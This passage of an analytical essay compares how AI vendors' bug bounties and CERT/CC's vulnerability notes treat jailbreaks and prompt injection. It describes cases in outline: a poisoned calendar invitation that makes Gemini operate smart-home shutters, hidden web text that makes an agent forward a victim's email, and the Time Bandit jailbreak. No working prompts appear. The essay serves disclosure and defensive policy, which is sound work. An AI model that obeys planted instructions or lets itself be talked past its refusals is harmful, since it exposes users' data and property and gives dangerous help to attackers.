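Each component did roughly what its designers intended. A calendar accepts invitations from other people, an assistant reads the calendar, and a smart-home tool carries out the commands it receives. Someone who counts only code defects as vulnerabilities would struggle to find one here. The attack clearly qualifies under the impact criterion, because a stranger who sends an invitation is entitled to propose a meeting but not to operate the windows. The harm is a loss of integrity, and it could lead to a burglary if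 the assistant controlled a door lock instead of shutters.

Under Google's rules, the result depends on what the planted text makes Gemini do. If the event made Gemini insult the victim, it would be a content problem. If it planted a lasting instruction that distorted Gemini's later answers, it could count as context manipulation, worth up to $5,000. If it opened the shutters, the report could earn up to $20,000. The hardest case to classify is an event that makes Gemini state the wrong time for another meeting. Nothing in the account has changed, but the victim may miss the meeting. Google's 2023 entry on decisions that affect victims might cover this, though it seems to have been written for automated decisions. Manipulated output is similarly hard to classify under Microsoft's current table.

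Sample criteria from the bounty platform HackerOne also rank injections by result. They rate an injection that uses an assistant to change another user's password as Critical, with a suggested bounty of $7,000. They rate an injection that modifies another user's settings one level lower.

Google can also guard against rogue actions without making the model harder to fool. It could require the owner to confirm before a door unlocks, or disable the smart-home tool while the model is reading text from outsiders. Kotsovinos and Flynn recommend similar controls for agents, including careful limits on their powers. Such controls have the same role as the date check on the shop's server in version (c). There are fewer places to put a control against a content jailbreak because the harmful result is the text itself, although a filter can still inspect it before the user sees it.

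### Google's reasons for excluding jailbreaks

Brown and Jaycox gave three reasons for the original exclusion. They also described a problem with reproducing reports, which affects all of Google's work on generative AI. Kotsovinos and Flynn added another reason in 2025, when they explained why content problems belong in each product's feedback form.

| Reason | Concerns | Does it apply to the calendar attack? |
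|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks typically affect only the user's own session | Impact | No |
| It is hard to tell when two jailbreaks are duplicates | Mechanism | Yes, since an attacker can reword the event |
| There may be infinitely many, and fully preventing them may be infeasible | Mechanism | Yes, for the model's obedience |
| The same input may not produce the same output twice | Mechanism | Yes |
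| Content problems need long-term training across the whole model | Mechanism | In part, since software can also block the action |

Of the arguments given, only the one about the user's own session distinguishes jailbreaks from the injections that Google rewards. That argument is persuasive for content jailbreaks, though Brown and Jaycox said only "typically". Their complaint was that the impact is hard to assess, and they accepted that jailbreaks have "real, negative effects". The session argument is weaker for agents, because a user's own session can include tools that reach other people's systems.

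Duplicates are a problem partly because Google pays the first person to report a flaw, so it has to decide whether a second report describes the same one. In ordinary software, reviewers can usually call two reports duplicates if one fix closes both, but with jailbreaks they may not know whether it does until someone has retrained the model. Meanwhile, a researcher could submit the same trick in fifty wordings and ask for fifty rewards.

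Google's experience with its open-source bug bounty makes this concern more credible. Google stopped taking reports because of a rise in automated submissions, most of them invalid, according to *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026). Language models can produce variations on a jailbreak at least as easily as dubious bug reports. But a program could reduce the problem by rewarding only jailbreaks that work across many different requests, or by treating all wordings of one technique as a single finding.

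In December 2024, Brown and Jaycox announced that Google would offer targeted grants for researchers to explore out-of-scope flaws, including jailbreaks, so that it could develop objective ways to rate their impact and recognise duplicates. They did not promise to change the scope, and the program that opened ten months later still excluded jailbreaks. The grant plan suggests that Google's security staff considered the exclusion a practical decision that better methods could change. If jailbreaks were outside security by definition, Google would have had little reason to fund research on rating them.

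Jailbreak reports are hard to reproduce, but no more so than reports of other attacks, such as a poisoned calendar event. Brown and Jaycox explain that when an input fails, staff cannot tell whether they have made a mistake, the report is wrong, or the flaw appears "about once every hundred times". Small differences between related models, or a change in tuning, can make a flaw disappear and return. Google's abuse rules already accounted for this kind of uncertainty by making probability one of the two factors in the reward. An attack that works once in a hundred attempts is less serious than one that always works, unless the attacker can easily try a hundred times.

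### The argument that there is no discrete fix

Google's points about infinite variety and long-term training are part of a broader argument that other companies also make. Bug bounties are based on the assumption that an engineer can use a report to find the faulty part, change it and check that the attack no longer works. A jailbreak offers no comparable part to change, because blocking one wording leaves the others, and retraining the model is slow, affects its behaviour elsewhere and doesn't guarantee a fix. OpenAI has stated the conclusion most directly, writing in a policy that such issues "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly".

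The argument supports the claim that jailbreaks are awkward for a bounty program better than the claim that they are not vulnerabilities. Neither CERT/CC's definition of a vulnerability nor the CVE Program's requires that a fix exist. A vendor can also make an attack harder without preventing it, and test whether a partial fix has lowered the success rate. If one looks only at the model, the argument also applies to the calendar attack, because nobody can list every sentence that might cause Gemini to open the shutters. Google still pays for reports of that attack, presumably because the result is serious and Google can add a control elsewhere in the system.

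Google's abuse program is an even clearer counterexample. Its rules distinguish security vulnerabilities, where a loophole needs a fix, from abuse risks, which are "often inherent to product features". In the rules, this phrase describes problems that Google pays for, though people sometimes cite it as Google's reason for rejecting jailbreaks. One example is a way to get large numbers of fake reviews past Google's defences and change a business's rating on Google Maps. Google cannot remove the flaw entirely without removing reviews. Another is a social app that lets users look up which of their contacts have accounts. Unless the app limits the number of lookups, a spammer could use this feature to build a database. In these cases Google wants protections that make large-scale misuse harder, and it has offered up to $13,337 for reports that show where they are missing.

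Google therefore cannot be excluding jailbreaks only because they lack a complete fix. Impact explains the difference better, since manipulated ratings mislead the public, while a typical content jailbreak shows its author something they wanted to see.

A weaker version of the argument still holds. Google already knows that people can talk its models into breaking rules, and it does not reward reports of known issues. The training team may learn little from one more example, but it can use thousands of them to see which kinds of request succeed. Kotsovinos and Flynn say that the feedback form records details the safety teams need to diagnose the behaviour, such as the user's context and the model version. Written bug reports often lack these details.

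This is a good reason to collect reports of ordinary content jailbreaks through the product. It is less convincing for the rare jailbreak that reliably produces dangerous and otherwise unavailable information, because one such report could be urgent. Under Google's public rules, that report goes to the same feedback form as reports of trivial jailbreaks.

### How other AI vendors write their rules

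Google's distinction between jailbreaks and unauthorised access to data is common in the industry. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Woods and Li, 2025) looked for disclosure policies at 264 companies whose products make substantial use of AI, drawn from nine product categories maintained by the market analyst Gartner. The search covered company websites, bounty platforms and standard security contact files. It found a policy or contact for 168 companies, while the other 96 had no visible way for an outsider to report a flaw.

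Only 48 companies mentioned AI flaws. The researchers divided the relevant passages into 422 units, each containing one idea, and sorted them by theme. Two researchers first coded the same 100 units independently. Their agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. One of them then coded the rest. The team also used archived pages to trace 205 changes to AI-related rules between 2018 and August 2025, so the study ends just before Google opened its AI VRP.

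The remaining 216 companies (82%) had no AI-specific policy. Piao and colleagues suggest that most vendors therefore seem to think their existing rules cover AI flaws. The lack of a policy is weak evidence for that, since 96 of the 216 had no channel for reporting flaws of any kind. A company whose policy doesn't mention AI may still accept reports of AI flaws. Cursor's policy did not mention AI, but the company had patched a prompt injection that let an attacker run code.

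The policies that mentioned AI were fairly consistent about access to data but much less consistent about what a model writes. The table shows how many times policies placed some of the main flaw types in or out of scope.

| Flaw type | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Failure of authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
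| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Flaws described by the security goal they violated, such as control over who can read data, were in scope 91% of the time, compared with 3 of 11 mentions of jailbreaking. This fits the impact criterion, but the numbers are small and the categories overlap. A prompt injection that leaks a customer's records is also unauthorised access to data, so its classification may depend on the reporter's wording. Unauthorised access also breaks a rule by definition, so it is unsurprising that companies accept reports of it.

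Eight vendors said they excluded flaws that had no demonstrable impact, and four said the risk was low. Seven said the model was behaving as expected, five said they could not reproduce such flaws consistently, and only two said the flaws could not be patched. The argument that these flaws have no discrete fix is thus less common in written policies than its prominence at Google and OpenAI might suggest.

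Piao and colleagues see two broad views behind these policies. On one view, AI flaws fit the rules that companies already have. If an attack leaks sensitive data, the vendor should pay for the report whether the attacker used SQL injection or prompt injection. People now expect AI companies to prevent harmful content as well, though nobody expects a spell-checker to refuse to correct an abusive letter. The comparison is helpful for insults, but unlike a spell-checker, an AI can also supply dangerous knowledge that the writer lacked.

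On the other view, AI flaws need their own rules because different people handle them. Several companies direct AI reports to a separate safety address, and the researchers suggest, exaggerating deliberately, that ordinary bugs go to software engineers and AI bugs to data scientists. A data scientist may be able to fix a flaw only by retraining the model. Piao and colleagues take the statements by OpenAI and Google as a sign that vendors are selling products they know they can never fully fix. They contrast this with Anthropic, which was more hopeful and expanded its bounty to cover jailbreaks because it expected safeguards to improve. The researchers are sceptical of that too, since the software industry has long shipped insecure products and repaired them later.

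The exclusions leave out much of what the public reports. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents that Piao and colleagues linked to these vendors, but only 5% of the vendors accepted such problems as vulnerability reports. The researchers recommend dedicated reporting channels and monitoring of trends, which is close to what Google says its feedback forms are for, and do not argue that bounties should cover these problems. The incident figures come largely from news stories and public submissions, where an offensive chatbot is much easier to notice than a quiet theft of data.

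## OpenAI: separate programs for security flaws, agent harms and biological-risk jailbreaks

OpenAI shares Google's view that jailbreaks don't fit an ordinary bug bounty, but it pays for a few of them. It runs one bounty for security flaws, another for harm caused by its agents, and a private one for jailbreaks that extract dangerous biological knowledge. Someone who gets past a refusal in an OpenAI product may therefore earn nothing, a few hundred dollars or $50,000. Neither impact nor mechanism alone predicts the amount.

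### Where a report goes

The Security Bug Bounty is the oldest of the three programs. When OpenAI opened it in April 2023, most rewards were between $200 and $300 and the maximum was $20,000 (Fortune, 2023). OpenAI later raised the maximum to $100,000, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Offering $100K Bounties for Critical Vulnerabilities*. OpenAI raised the rates again in November 2026. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) lists a base reward of up to $30,000 for a critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT. Exceptional findings can still earn $100,000 before bonuses.

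In its 2024 rules for this program, OpenAI refused to pay for jailbreaks, or for getting a model to write malicious code or explain "how to do bad things". Its reason was that such issues have no discrete fix. The content of prompts and responses could qualify only if it had an additional, directly verifiable security impact on a service in the program. OpenAI also excluded code that ran inside ChatGPT's isolated environment, because running code there is an intended feature. Microsoft gave a similar answer when John Russell reported running commands in Copilot's isolated environment.

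OpenAI (2026) opened the Safety Bug Bounty to the public on 25 March 2026. It accepts reports of misuse and safety problems, including ones that OpenAI would not class as security vulnerabilities. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned a series of temporary contests into the permanent, private Bio Bounty Program. The Safety program's maximum in this table comes from SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*.

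| Program | What it rewards | Who can take part | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security Bug Bounty | Security flaws, including access to data or features beyond a user's permissions | The public | $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses |
| Safety Bug Bounty | Harmful actions by agents, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, ways around account bans and similar controls | The public | $7,500 |
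| Bio Bounty Program | Universal jailbreaks that defeat a biosafety challenge | Accepted applicants who sign a non-disclosure agreement | $50,000 |

The Safety and Security teams both triage reports sent to the Safety program and may move them between the two programs, depending on "scope and ownership". For example, if hidden text on a web page makes ChatGPT's agent forward the victim's email to a stranger, the report belongs in the Safety program. If anyone can read another customer's mail by changing an account number in a request, the report belongs in the Security program, because the software has failed to check permissions. A finding that combines both problems could end up in either program.

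For biology jailbreaks, OpenAI invites researchers to apply to its private campaigns and does not offer to forward reports from its public programs. Someone who finds such a jailbreak by accident would have to apply and sign the agreement before competing for the reward.

OpenAI therefore separates its two public programs partly by mechanism. The hidden text in the web page counts as a vulnerability under the impact criterion because it exposes someone's private mail. Microsoft gave EchoLeak, a similar attack, a CVE number and its highest severity rating. OpenAI lists such attacks under the Safety program, where the top reward is half of what Google offers for reports of data theft through its AI products. A serious case could earn more if OpenAI moved it to the Security program, but researchers cannot count on that when they decide what to look for.

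### The rules for agents

OpenAI describes three kinds of agent failure that qualify for the Safety program:

- **A hijacked agent.** An attacker's text reliably takes over a victim's agent and makes it perform a harmful action or leak the victim's sensitive information. The attack must work at least 50% of the time.
- **Misuse of OpenAI's own website.** One of OpenAI's agents performs a forbidden action there at scale.
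- **Any other potentially harmful action by an agent.** The report must indicate "plausible and material harm".

The hijacking rule requires a victim, as Microsoft and Google usually do. The other two rules are broader. The website rule allows the company itself to be the victim, which Microsoft's ratings for prompt injection don't, and the last rule doesn't restrict who suffers the harm. An agent that gives its own user an improper refund, as in version (b) of the refund agent, could therefore qualify. But the agent would have to be one of OpenAI's products, such as its Atlas browser or its programming agent Codex. A shop that built its own refund agent on an OpenAI model would need its own reporting channel.

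"Plausible" harm is easier to show than actual harm, and there is a practical reason to require only the former. According to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*, researchers must use their own test accounts as the victims and must not put real accounts at risk. They can show that a planted message empties a test inbox, but OpenAI has to judge what the same message would do to a customer.

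The 50% rule presumably exists because OpenAI's staff have to reproduce a report before anyone can act on it. Google's staff had trouble reproducing flaws that appear about once in a hundred attempts. But the rule is a poor measure of danger, because an attacker who sends a message to a thousand people and succeeds with one in ten still hijacks about a hundred agents.

*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the 50% requirement far too high. It also quotes more lenient wording from the program's detailed rules, which accept "partial or probabilistic exploits" if the result has a high impact and the researcher can show that it wasn't a fluke. The requirement may therefore be more of a default than a strict limit. But a researcher with a dangerous attack that works 20% of the time could still read OpenAI's announcement and decide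 not to report the attack.

OpenAI excludes general jailbreaks and gives two easy examples, one that makes a model use rude language and another that obtains information anyone could find with a search engine. These don't settle whether a jailbreak that produces dangerous, hard-to-find instructions is in scope. OpenAI excludes content bypasses "without demonstrable safety or abuse impact", which seems to allow reports of such a jailbreak, but it also states without qualification that jailbreaks are out of scope. Unless the instructions concern biology, the researcher's best chance of having the report accepted is an exception that OpenAI applies case by case.

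### An exception that also requires a fix

OpenAI may reward a flaw outside its listed categories if the flaw both opens a direct path to user harm and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The first condition concerns impact, and the second concerns mechanism, because it depends on whether engineers can identify something to change.

Suppose two researchers each get an agent to delete a user's files in a way the listed categories don't cover. One encodes the forbidden request so that a filter misses it. The other keeps pressing over a long conversation until the model stops refusing. The damage is the same, but OpenAI could fix the first flaw by decoding text before filtering it, while fixing the second seems to require retraining. A narrow reading of the exception would cover only the first.

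The second condition can be read more broadly, because a remedy doesn't have to make the model harder to persuade. OpenAI could stop both attacks by requiring the user to confirm every deletion. Content jailbreaks leave fewer places for such a control, so in practice the second condition may exclude them much more often than it excludes agent failures. The impact criterion alone would have roughly the same effect.

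The condition still puts a burden on outside researchers. ITPro reports that every issue in the Safety program, not only the exceptional ones, must be addressable through a clear set of steps or mitigations. OpenAI said it wants to reward "bug fixes" and cannot reward "requests for general product improvements". Researchers can see what an agent did, but they usually can't see how OpenAI built the filters and permissions around it. They could document serious harm and still lose the reward because they proposed the wrong repair or missed a simple one.

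The requirement is a sensible way to spend a limited budget, because OpenAI gains more from a report that leads to a repair than from one that leads to a discussion. It is less suited to judging severity, since a harmful flaw that nobody knows how to fix is at least as serious as one with an easy fix, and customers may have a greater need to know about it.

### Why OpenAI pays for text about biology

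The Bio Bounty Program reverses several of these rules. Participants win with a content jailbreak that gets a model to answer questions, and no agent has to act. Yet the reward is more than six times the Safety program's maximum and higher than the usual limit for a critical security flaw in ChatGPT.

OpenAI has run such contests since July 2025. The first, *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), concerned ChatGPT agent, which can use tools, but participants still had to extract answers to ten questions about biological and chemical dangers. A later contest, *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), defines success more precisely. One prompt had to produce answers to all five biosafety questions without setting off OpenAI's moderation system, and it had to do so in a clean chat, so participants could not prepare the model with earlier messages.

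"Universal" here means that the prompt works across a set of dangerous questions. It doesn't have to work on other companies' models or on every forbidden subject. The five questions are a sample, so a prompt that gets answers to all five might fail on a sixth. A prompt that gets answers to four may also be dangerous, and OpenAI can choose to pay a smaller award for it.

OpenAI's earlier contest, the *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025), offered $25,000 for the first single prompt to clear ten questions and $10,000 to the first team to clear them with several prompts. Both would obtain the same ten answers, so the extra $15,000 was for the single prompt's universality.

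OpenAI gives little explanation beyond wanting to strengthen its safeguards. Anthropic runs a similar program and explains its reasoning more fully in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). The paper concerns people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, who want to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Biosecurity experts told Anthropic that AI would add to the risk mostly by helping these people repeatedly with long processes that require skill and often fail. A single fact would not help a would-be weapon-maker much, and Anthropic's measures are not meant to stop someone from learning the chemical formula for sarin. A universal jailbreak is more useful because it keeps working as the questions change.

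Anthropic's tests suggested that finding a universal jailbreak takes experts a lot of effort, but a novice could copy the finished prompt. Anthropic therefore wants its bounty to attract jailbreaks that people might otherwise sell or share.

This argument relies on a wider kind of impact than the impact criterion allows, because any harm would come later and outside the AI system. Anthropic adopted these protections as a precaution and had not established that Claude Opus 4, the first model to receive them, could give help of this kind. The high rewards therefore reflect how bad the worst outcome would be, rather than evidence that anyone has come close to it.

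### What Anthropic pays for

In August 2024, Anthropic invited researchers to test unreleased safeguards and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. It raised the maximum to $25,000 in May 2025. As of May 2026, Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offered up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak. Anthropic takes reports of cyber jailbreaks in its model Fable 5 through a separate program.

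Anthropic defines a universal jailbreak as a technique that reliably gets forbidden answers whatever the question, whereas a narrow jailbreak depends on the details of one question or context. To earn a reward, a universal jailbreak must get past the company's Constitutional Classifiers, separate language models that monitor Claude's inputs and outputs and block a narrow range of harmful information. Accepted participants receive a set of harmful biological questions and free access to a protected model.

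OpenAI's published terms focus on whether a prompt gets the model to answer the questions, whereas Anthropic pays more for more detailed and accurate answers. Anthropic's method is closer to measuring danger, because some jailbreaks make the model much less capable, and confident but wrong answers would give a weapon-maker little help.

The published results suggest that universal jailbreaks are rare enough for a bounty to handle. In an early test, Anthropic asked 183 participants to get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions and counted a jailbreak as universal only if it worked on all ten. Another challenge drew 339 participants and more than 300,000 chat interactions, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Four teams passed all eight levels and shared $55,000. One used a universal jailbreak, another used a borderline-universal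 one, and the other two combined individual jailbreaks, so a determined group could reach the same answers without a universal technique.

These programs weaken Google's practical objections to paying for jailbreaks. Google's staff worried about duplicates and endless variations. A fixed set of questions gives reviewers a clear test, and requiring a single technique that gets the model to answer all of them removes most trivial entries. Reviewers still have to decide whether a reworded technique is new, but in far fewer cases.

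The programs also weaken the argument that a jailbreak has no discrete fix. When Anthropic learns of one, it can have a language model generate many similar attacks and then train the classifiers to block them, aiming to respond within days or weeks. In Anthropic's research, this greatly reduced the success of attacks similar to the reported one and had a smaller effect on others. Spring and colleagues would call that a mitigation rather than a fix, but it is a change to a specific component, and engineers can test whether it worked.

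Anthropic uses the word "vulnerability" more loosely than OpenAI. Its web form for universal biology jailbreaks is on a page called *Public Vulnerability Reporting*, and its confidentiality terms refer to "jailbreaks/vulnerabilities". But it sends "technical vulnerabilities", such as SQL injection, to a different team under a different policy, so the two companies sort reports in much the same way despite their different terminology.

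### A reward without a public record

OpenAI's Safety program creates a third category between security vulnerabilities and unpaid feedback. Its main advantage is that OpenAI can deal with a problem without first deciding whether it is a vulnerability. Microsoft and Tenable disagreed about whether a malicious file name crossed a security boundary, and Microsoft rejected Tenable's report. Under OpenAI's rules, a comparable report could earn a reward if the attack was reliable and harmful enough, even if the security team did not consider it a vulnerability. The report would also reach people who work on model behaviour.

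OpenAI (2025) can issue CVE numbers for its own products and does so for "technical security vulnerabilities" that outsiders report. These are flaws that could reasonably compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its systems, software or data. An agent that sends a customer's mail to a stranger plainly compromises confidentiality, but OpenAI decides whether the flaw in its own product is also "technical".

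OpenAI offers rewards in its announcement of the Safety program but doesn't mention CVE numbers or advisories. If OpenAI repairs a flaw in the agent that could have let strangers read a company's mail, the company might therefore never learn of it. Microsoft's customers also had nothing to install after EchoLeak, but they could learn from Microsoft's public record what had been exposed and look for signs of an attack.

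The programs have different confidentiality rules. SecurityWeek reports that the Safety program follows the Security program's rules with some additions. Under the 2024 version of those rules, researchers had to keep a flaw confidential until OpenAI authorised publication, which it aimed to do within 90 days. The terms of the GPT-5.5 biology contest set no target for authorising publication, and the non-disclosure agreement covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Participants in Anthropic's program may reveal that it exists and that they belong to it, but they need express permission to discuss any jailbreak, even one Anthropic has already resolved.

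Anthropic treats software flaws very differently from biology jailbreaks. In *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), it shortened its disclosure window for software flaws from 90 days to 30 for serious ones and 45 for the rest. Biology jailbreaks warrant more caution because a published prompt could help an attacker, and a mitigation may not stop a slightly different version. That justifies withholding the prompt and the answers, but it is a weaker reason to withhold the discovery date, the affected model, and whether the company's changes worked. Anthropic has published a little of this in summary, reporting that its bounty and other tests revealed "a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks" and that it had found effective remedies.

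The Effective Altruism Forum essay objects to the programs' narrow scope and secrecy. It recommends paying for any jailbreak that gives substantial help with weapons or cyberattacks, and giving people without a record in the field a way into the private programs. It also points out that a terrorist group would need only one successful attempt. This is a fair objection to requiring a biology jailbreak to work reliably, although OpenAI's 50% rule applies to hijacked agents.

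According to the essay, the Safety program had rewarded only six reports since July 2025, eight months before OpenAI publicly announced the program. The average payment over the latest three months was $250, the program's minimum. The author thinks the most likely explanation is that OpenAI's systems are already mostly robust, but also considers it possible that few researchers know about the program or that OpenAI is keeping its costs down. Six rewards are too few to decide between these explanations. As the essay suggests, OpenAI could help by publishing examples of accepted and rejected reports.

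Researchers outside the private programs may also struggle to get a reply. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) reported on 5 December that, by one researcher's account, the researcher had described several ways around the protections of Anthropic's chatbots in July but could not get the company to answer emails, and a jailbreak still worked. Anthropic has a public form for jailbreaks, but it asks only for universal ones that concern biological threats.

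## CERT/CC: jailbreaks published as vulnerabilities without any tool use

Microsoft, Google and OpenAI keep ordinary content jailbreaks out of their vulnerability programs. In 2025, however, the disclosure coordinator CERT/CC published two notes on jailbreaks of chat services and called the jailbreaks vulnerabilities, although they produced only text. The notes are in CERT/CC's public database, which also covers flaws in network protocols and file-copying software.

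### The two notes

CERT/CC's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) describes a technique nicknamed Time Bandit, in which the user sets a conversation in a historical period and gradually moves it towards a forbidden subject. SC Media reports that Dave Kuszmar, who discovered it in November 2024, went to CERT/CC after failing to reach OpenAI directly. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) covers two more techniques, one based on fiction and the other on questions about how a model should refuse. Both worked on many companies' models with almost identical wording.

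| | January note | April note |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 30 January 2025 | 25 April 2025 |
| Reported by | Kuszmar | Kuszmar (fiction) and Jacob Liddle (questions about refusing) |
| Services affected | ChatGPT, running GPT-4o | ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok and Mistral; Meta AI for the fiction technique only |
| Warning before publication | 45 days | 50 days for most of the companies, 17 for X |
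| Company statement in the note | OpenAI | DeepSeek |
| CVE number | None | None |

OpenAI thanked Kuszmar and said it was always working to make its models more robust against "exploits, including jailbreaks". It did not say whether it considered Time Bandit a vulnerability. CERT/CC reported that OpenAI had mitigated the problem.

DeepSeek disagreed with the classification. The report it received apparently included what looked like DeepSeek's system prompt and internal settings. The company concluded that the model had made them up and that no information had leaked. It called the technique a "traditional jailbreak attack" and not an "architectural-level vulnerability", but promised to keep improving its protections. CERT/CC lists DeepSeek as "Not Affected", although the body of the same note names DeepSeek among the affected services.

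The other companies' views are unknown. CERT/CC wrote that various vendors had sent statements and changed their services, but its entries for Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and X contain no statement. Microsoft has no entry, although CERT/CC lists Copilot among the affected services.

In January, CERT/CC said that an attacker could use the jailbreak to get instructions for making weapons or drugs and, at scale, to mass-produce phishing emails and malware. It added that a legitimate service could act as a proxy that hides the attacker's activity. In April, it described the jailbreaks as "of low severity on their own" but said they were riskier because they worked on so many services.

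The evidence that the jailbreaks bypass safeguards is stronger than the evidence that they cause harm. CERT/CC reproduced Time Bandit several times in a row, and the news site BleepingComputer used it to get malware code from ChatGPT. Neither CERT/CC note describes a real attack or compares what the models produced with what an attacker could already find elsewhere.

### Is a refusal rule a security policy?

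CERT/CC did not explain in the notes why a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability, but its definition of a vulnerability, which depends on violating an explicit or implicit security policy, suggests a reason. Both notes describe the jailbreaks as bypassing the vendors' "security and safety guidelines". If those guidelines are part of a security policy, a working jailbreak reveals a vulnerability by definition, even if nobody loses data or money.

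One objection is that this would make every broken rule a vulnerability. AI companies forbid many things, so a model persuaded to write a rude poem would be in the same category as one that gives an attacker access to a mailbox. There are three replies, but none fully resolves the objection.

One criterion is that breaking a rule can reveal a flaw in a product only if the product enforces the rule. If a company forbids customers to share accounts but doesn't try to stop them, two people who share one have broken a contract without exposing a flaw. A refusal is different because the company trained the model to give it. This criterion excludes many rules, but getting a model to write a limerick would still qualify if the model was trained to refuse.

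Another option is to accept the broad category and use severity to separate serious cases from minor ones, as CERT/CC did in April. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that a class of security problem that will never be fully solved particularly needs a standard way to describe severity. That seems right, but the approach suits a coordinator better than a vendor, because CERT/CC can choose which reports to write up, whereas a vendor that accepted the broad definition would have to assess every jailbreak, however trivial.

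The remaining reply is that a jailbreak prompt is, strictly speaking, only an exploit. Resilient Cyber compares a jailbreak to the exploitation of a vulnerability. The vulnerability would be whatever condition in the product lets the prompt work, so fifty differently worded prompts might all exploit the same one. But nobody may know what that condition is. CERT/CC lists Time Bandit as two vulnerabilities in its machine-readable record, one for direct prompting and one for the search function, without showing that they have separate causes.

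A different objection is that refusal rules don't protect the system. When ChatGPT declines to explain how to build a weapon, the refusal protects people who may never have used ChatGPT. After a successful Time Bandit conversation, OpenAI's servers and its other customers' accounts were as safe as before. On this view, the refusal is a usage rule, and breaking it misuses the system without compromising its security.

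But security rules sometimes protect outsiders. For example, a mail server that forwards messages for anyone on the internet lets spammers reach strangers and hide where the spam came from. Administrators treat this as a security problem even if the server's own mail is safe. CERT/CC makes a similar point about a chat service acting as a proxy. The comparison is imperfect because the spammer had no right to use the mail server, while the jailbreaker is usually a legitimate user with a forbidden purpose.

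The strength of CERT/CC's argument may depend on whether the refusal rule controls access. Suppose a company answers detailed questions about viruses for laboratories it has vetted and refuses everyone else. A stranger who talks the model into answering has obtained something reserved for other people, which is very close to an ordinary authorisation failure. CERT/CC's argument is convincing in that case but weak for a rule against insults, which applies to everybody. The rules in its two notes, on subjects such as drugs, weapons and malware, are somewhere in between, since the companies were withholding dangerous help but apparently from all users.

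By CERT/CC's reasoning, the refund agent's empty promise in version (a) would also be a vulnerability if the 30-day limit is a security policy. In a chat product without tools, the limit looks more like a business rule that the model has described wrongly. The limit becomes a rule about who may do what once the agent can make payments.

### What the CVE rules allow

The second half of the CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability repeats CERT/CC's wording about violating a security policy. It appears in the *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), which were in force when CERT/CC published both notes, and in the *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), which took effect on 25 August 2026. The rules add that behaviour without a security impact should not count. But one of their examples of a security impact is "another violation of security policy", so the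 impact test still depends on what a security policy is.

Parts of the CVE rules support CERT/CC's approach. The bodies that issue CVE numbers must not decide solely on the type of technology, and the rules give AI as an example. They should issue a number whether or not a fix exists, which conflicts with the argument that jailbreaks don't qualify because they have no discrete fix. If they cannot decide after a good-faith effort, they should issue the number so that people can identify and discuss the "Vulnerability-like" issue. When they are unsure whether two problems can be fixed separately, they should issue only one number, which would keep reworded jailbreaks from filling the catalogue.

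The rules also give some weight to what a vendor promises. Physical attacks on a device normally don't count as vulnerabilities, but they can if the product has a security feature meant to resist them or the vendor makes a supported claim that it resists them. By analogy, a company that advertises its model's refusals as protection has a weaker case for saying that a bypass isn't a vulnerability.

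The provision on detection is an argument against CERT/CC's decision to publish jailbreaks as vulnerabilities. Under the 2024 version, getting past a detector should not count as a vulnerability unless, for example, the product explicitly claims to detect a specific pattern and fails. The 2026 version applies to "inherently imperfect" ways of detecting attacks or limiting exploits, except where the technique is fundamentally ineffective or a vendor's implementation of it has a specific vulnerability. The provision doesn't mention refusals, but they are certainly imperfect, and if they count as detection, most jailbreaks would be excluded.

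Time Bandit might still qualify. When CERT/CC tested it, ChatGPT removed the prompt, said that it violated the usage policies, and then answered it anyway. The filter had apparently detected the problem without stopping the reply. That looks more like a fault in how the product was built than a detector's failure to catch a clever question, and it gives engineers something specific to fix.

The exception for ineffective techniques could have the odd effect of giving a jailbreak a better claim to a CVE number when the safeguard it defeats is worse. Researchers who get past a safeguard almost every time could reasonably call it fundamentally ineffective.

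### Why no CVE followed

One likely reason is that ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI says it will generally not reserve CVE numbers for server-side issues, or assign them for fixes that only add an extra layer of defence. Other vendors do issue CVE numbers for hosted services, as Microsoft did for EchoLeak, and the CVE rules provide a tag for such services.

A vendor's refusal to assign a CVE number doesn't have to be final. The most appropriate issuing body, often the vendor, gets the first chance to assign one. If the flaw is already public and that body declines or doesn't respond within 72 hours, a supervising body called a Root must decide whether a vulnerability exists. Nobody may have asked for numbers for these jailbreaks, so the missing numbers don't show that the CVE Program considered the jailbreaks and rejected them.

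Assigning numbers to the April jailbreaks would also have been awkward. The rules call for separate numbers when products don't share the vulnerable code, or when it's unclear whether they do. One technique affected eight services and the other affected seven, so the catalogue could have needed as many as fifteen entries. CERT/CC covered both techniques in one note and presented the breadth of the problem as the main reason for concern.

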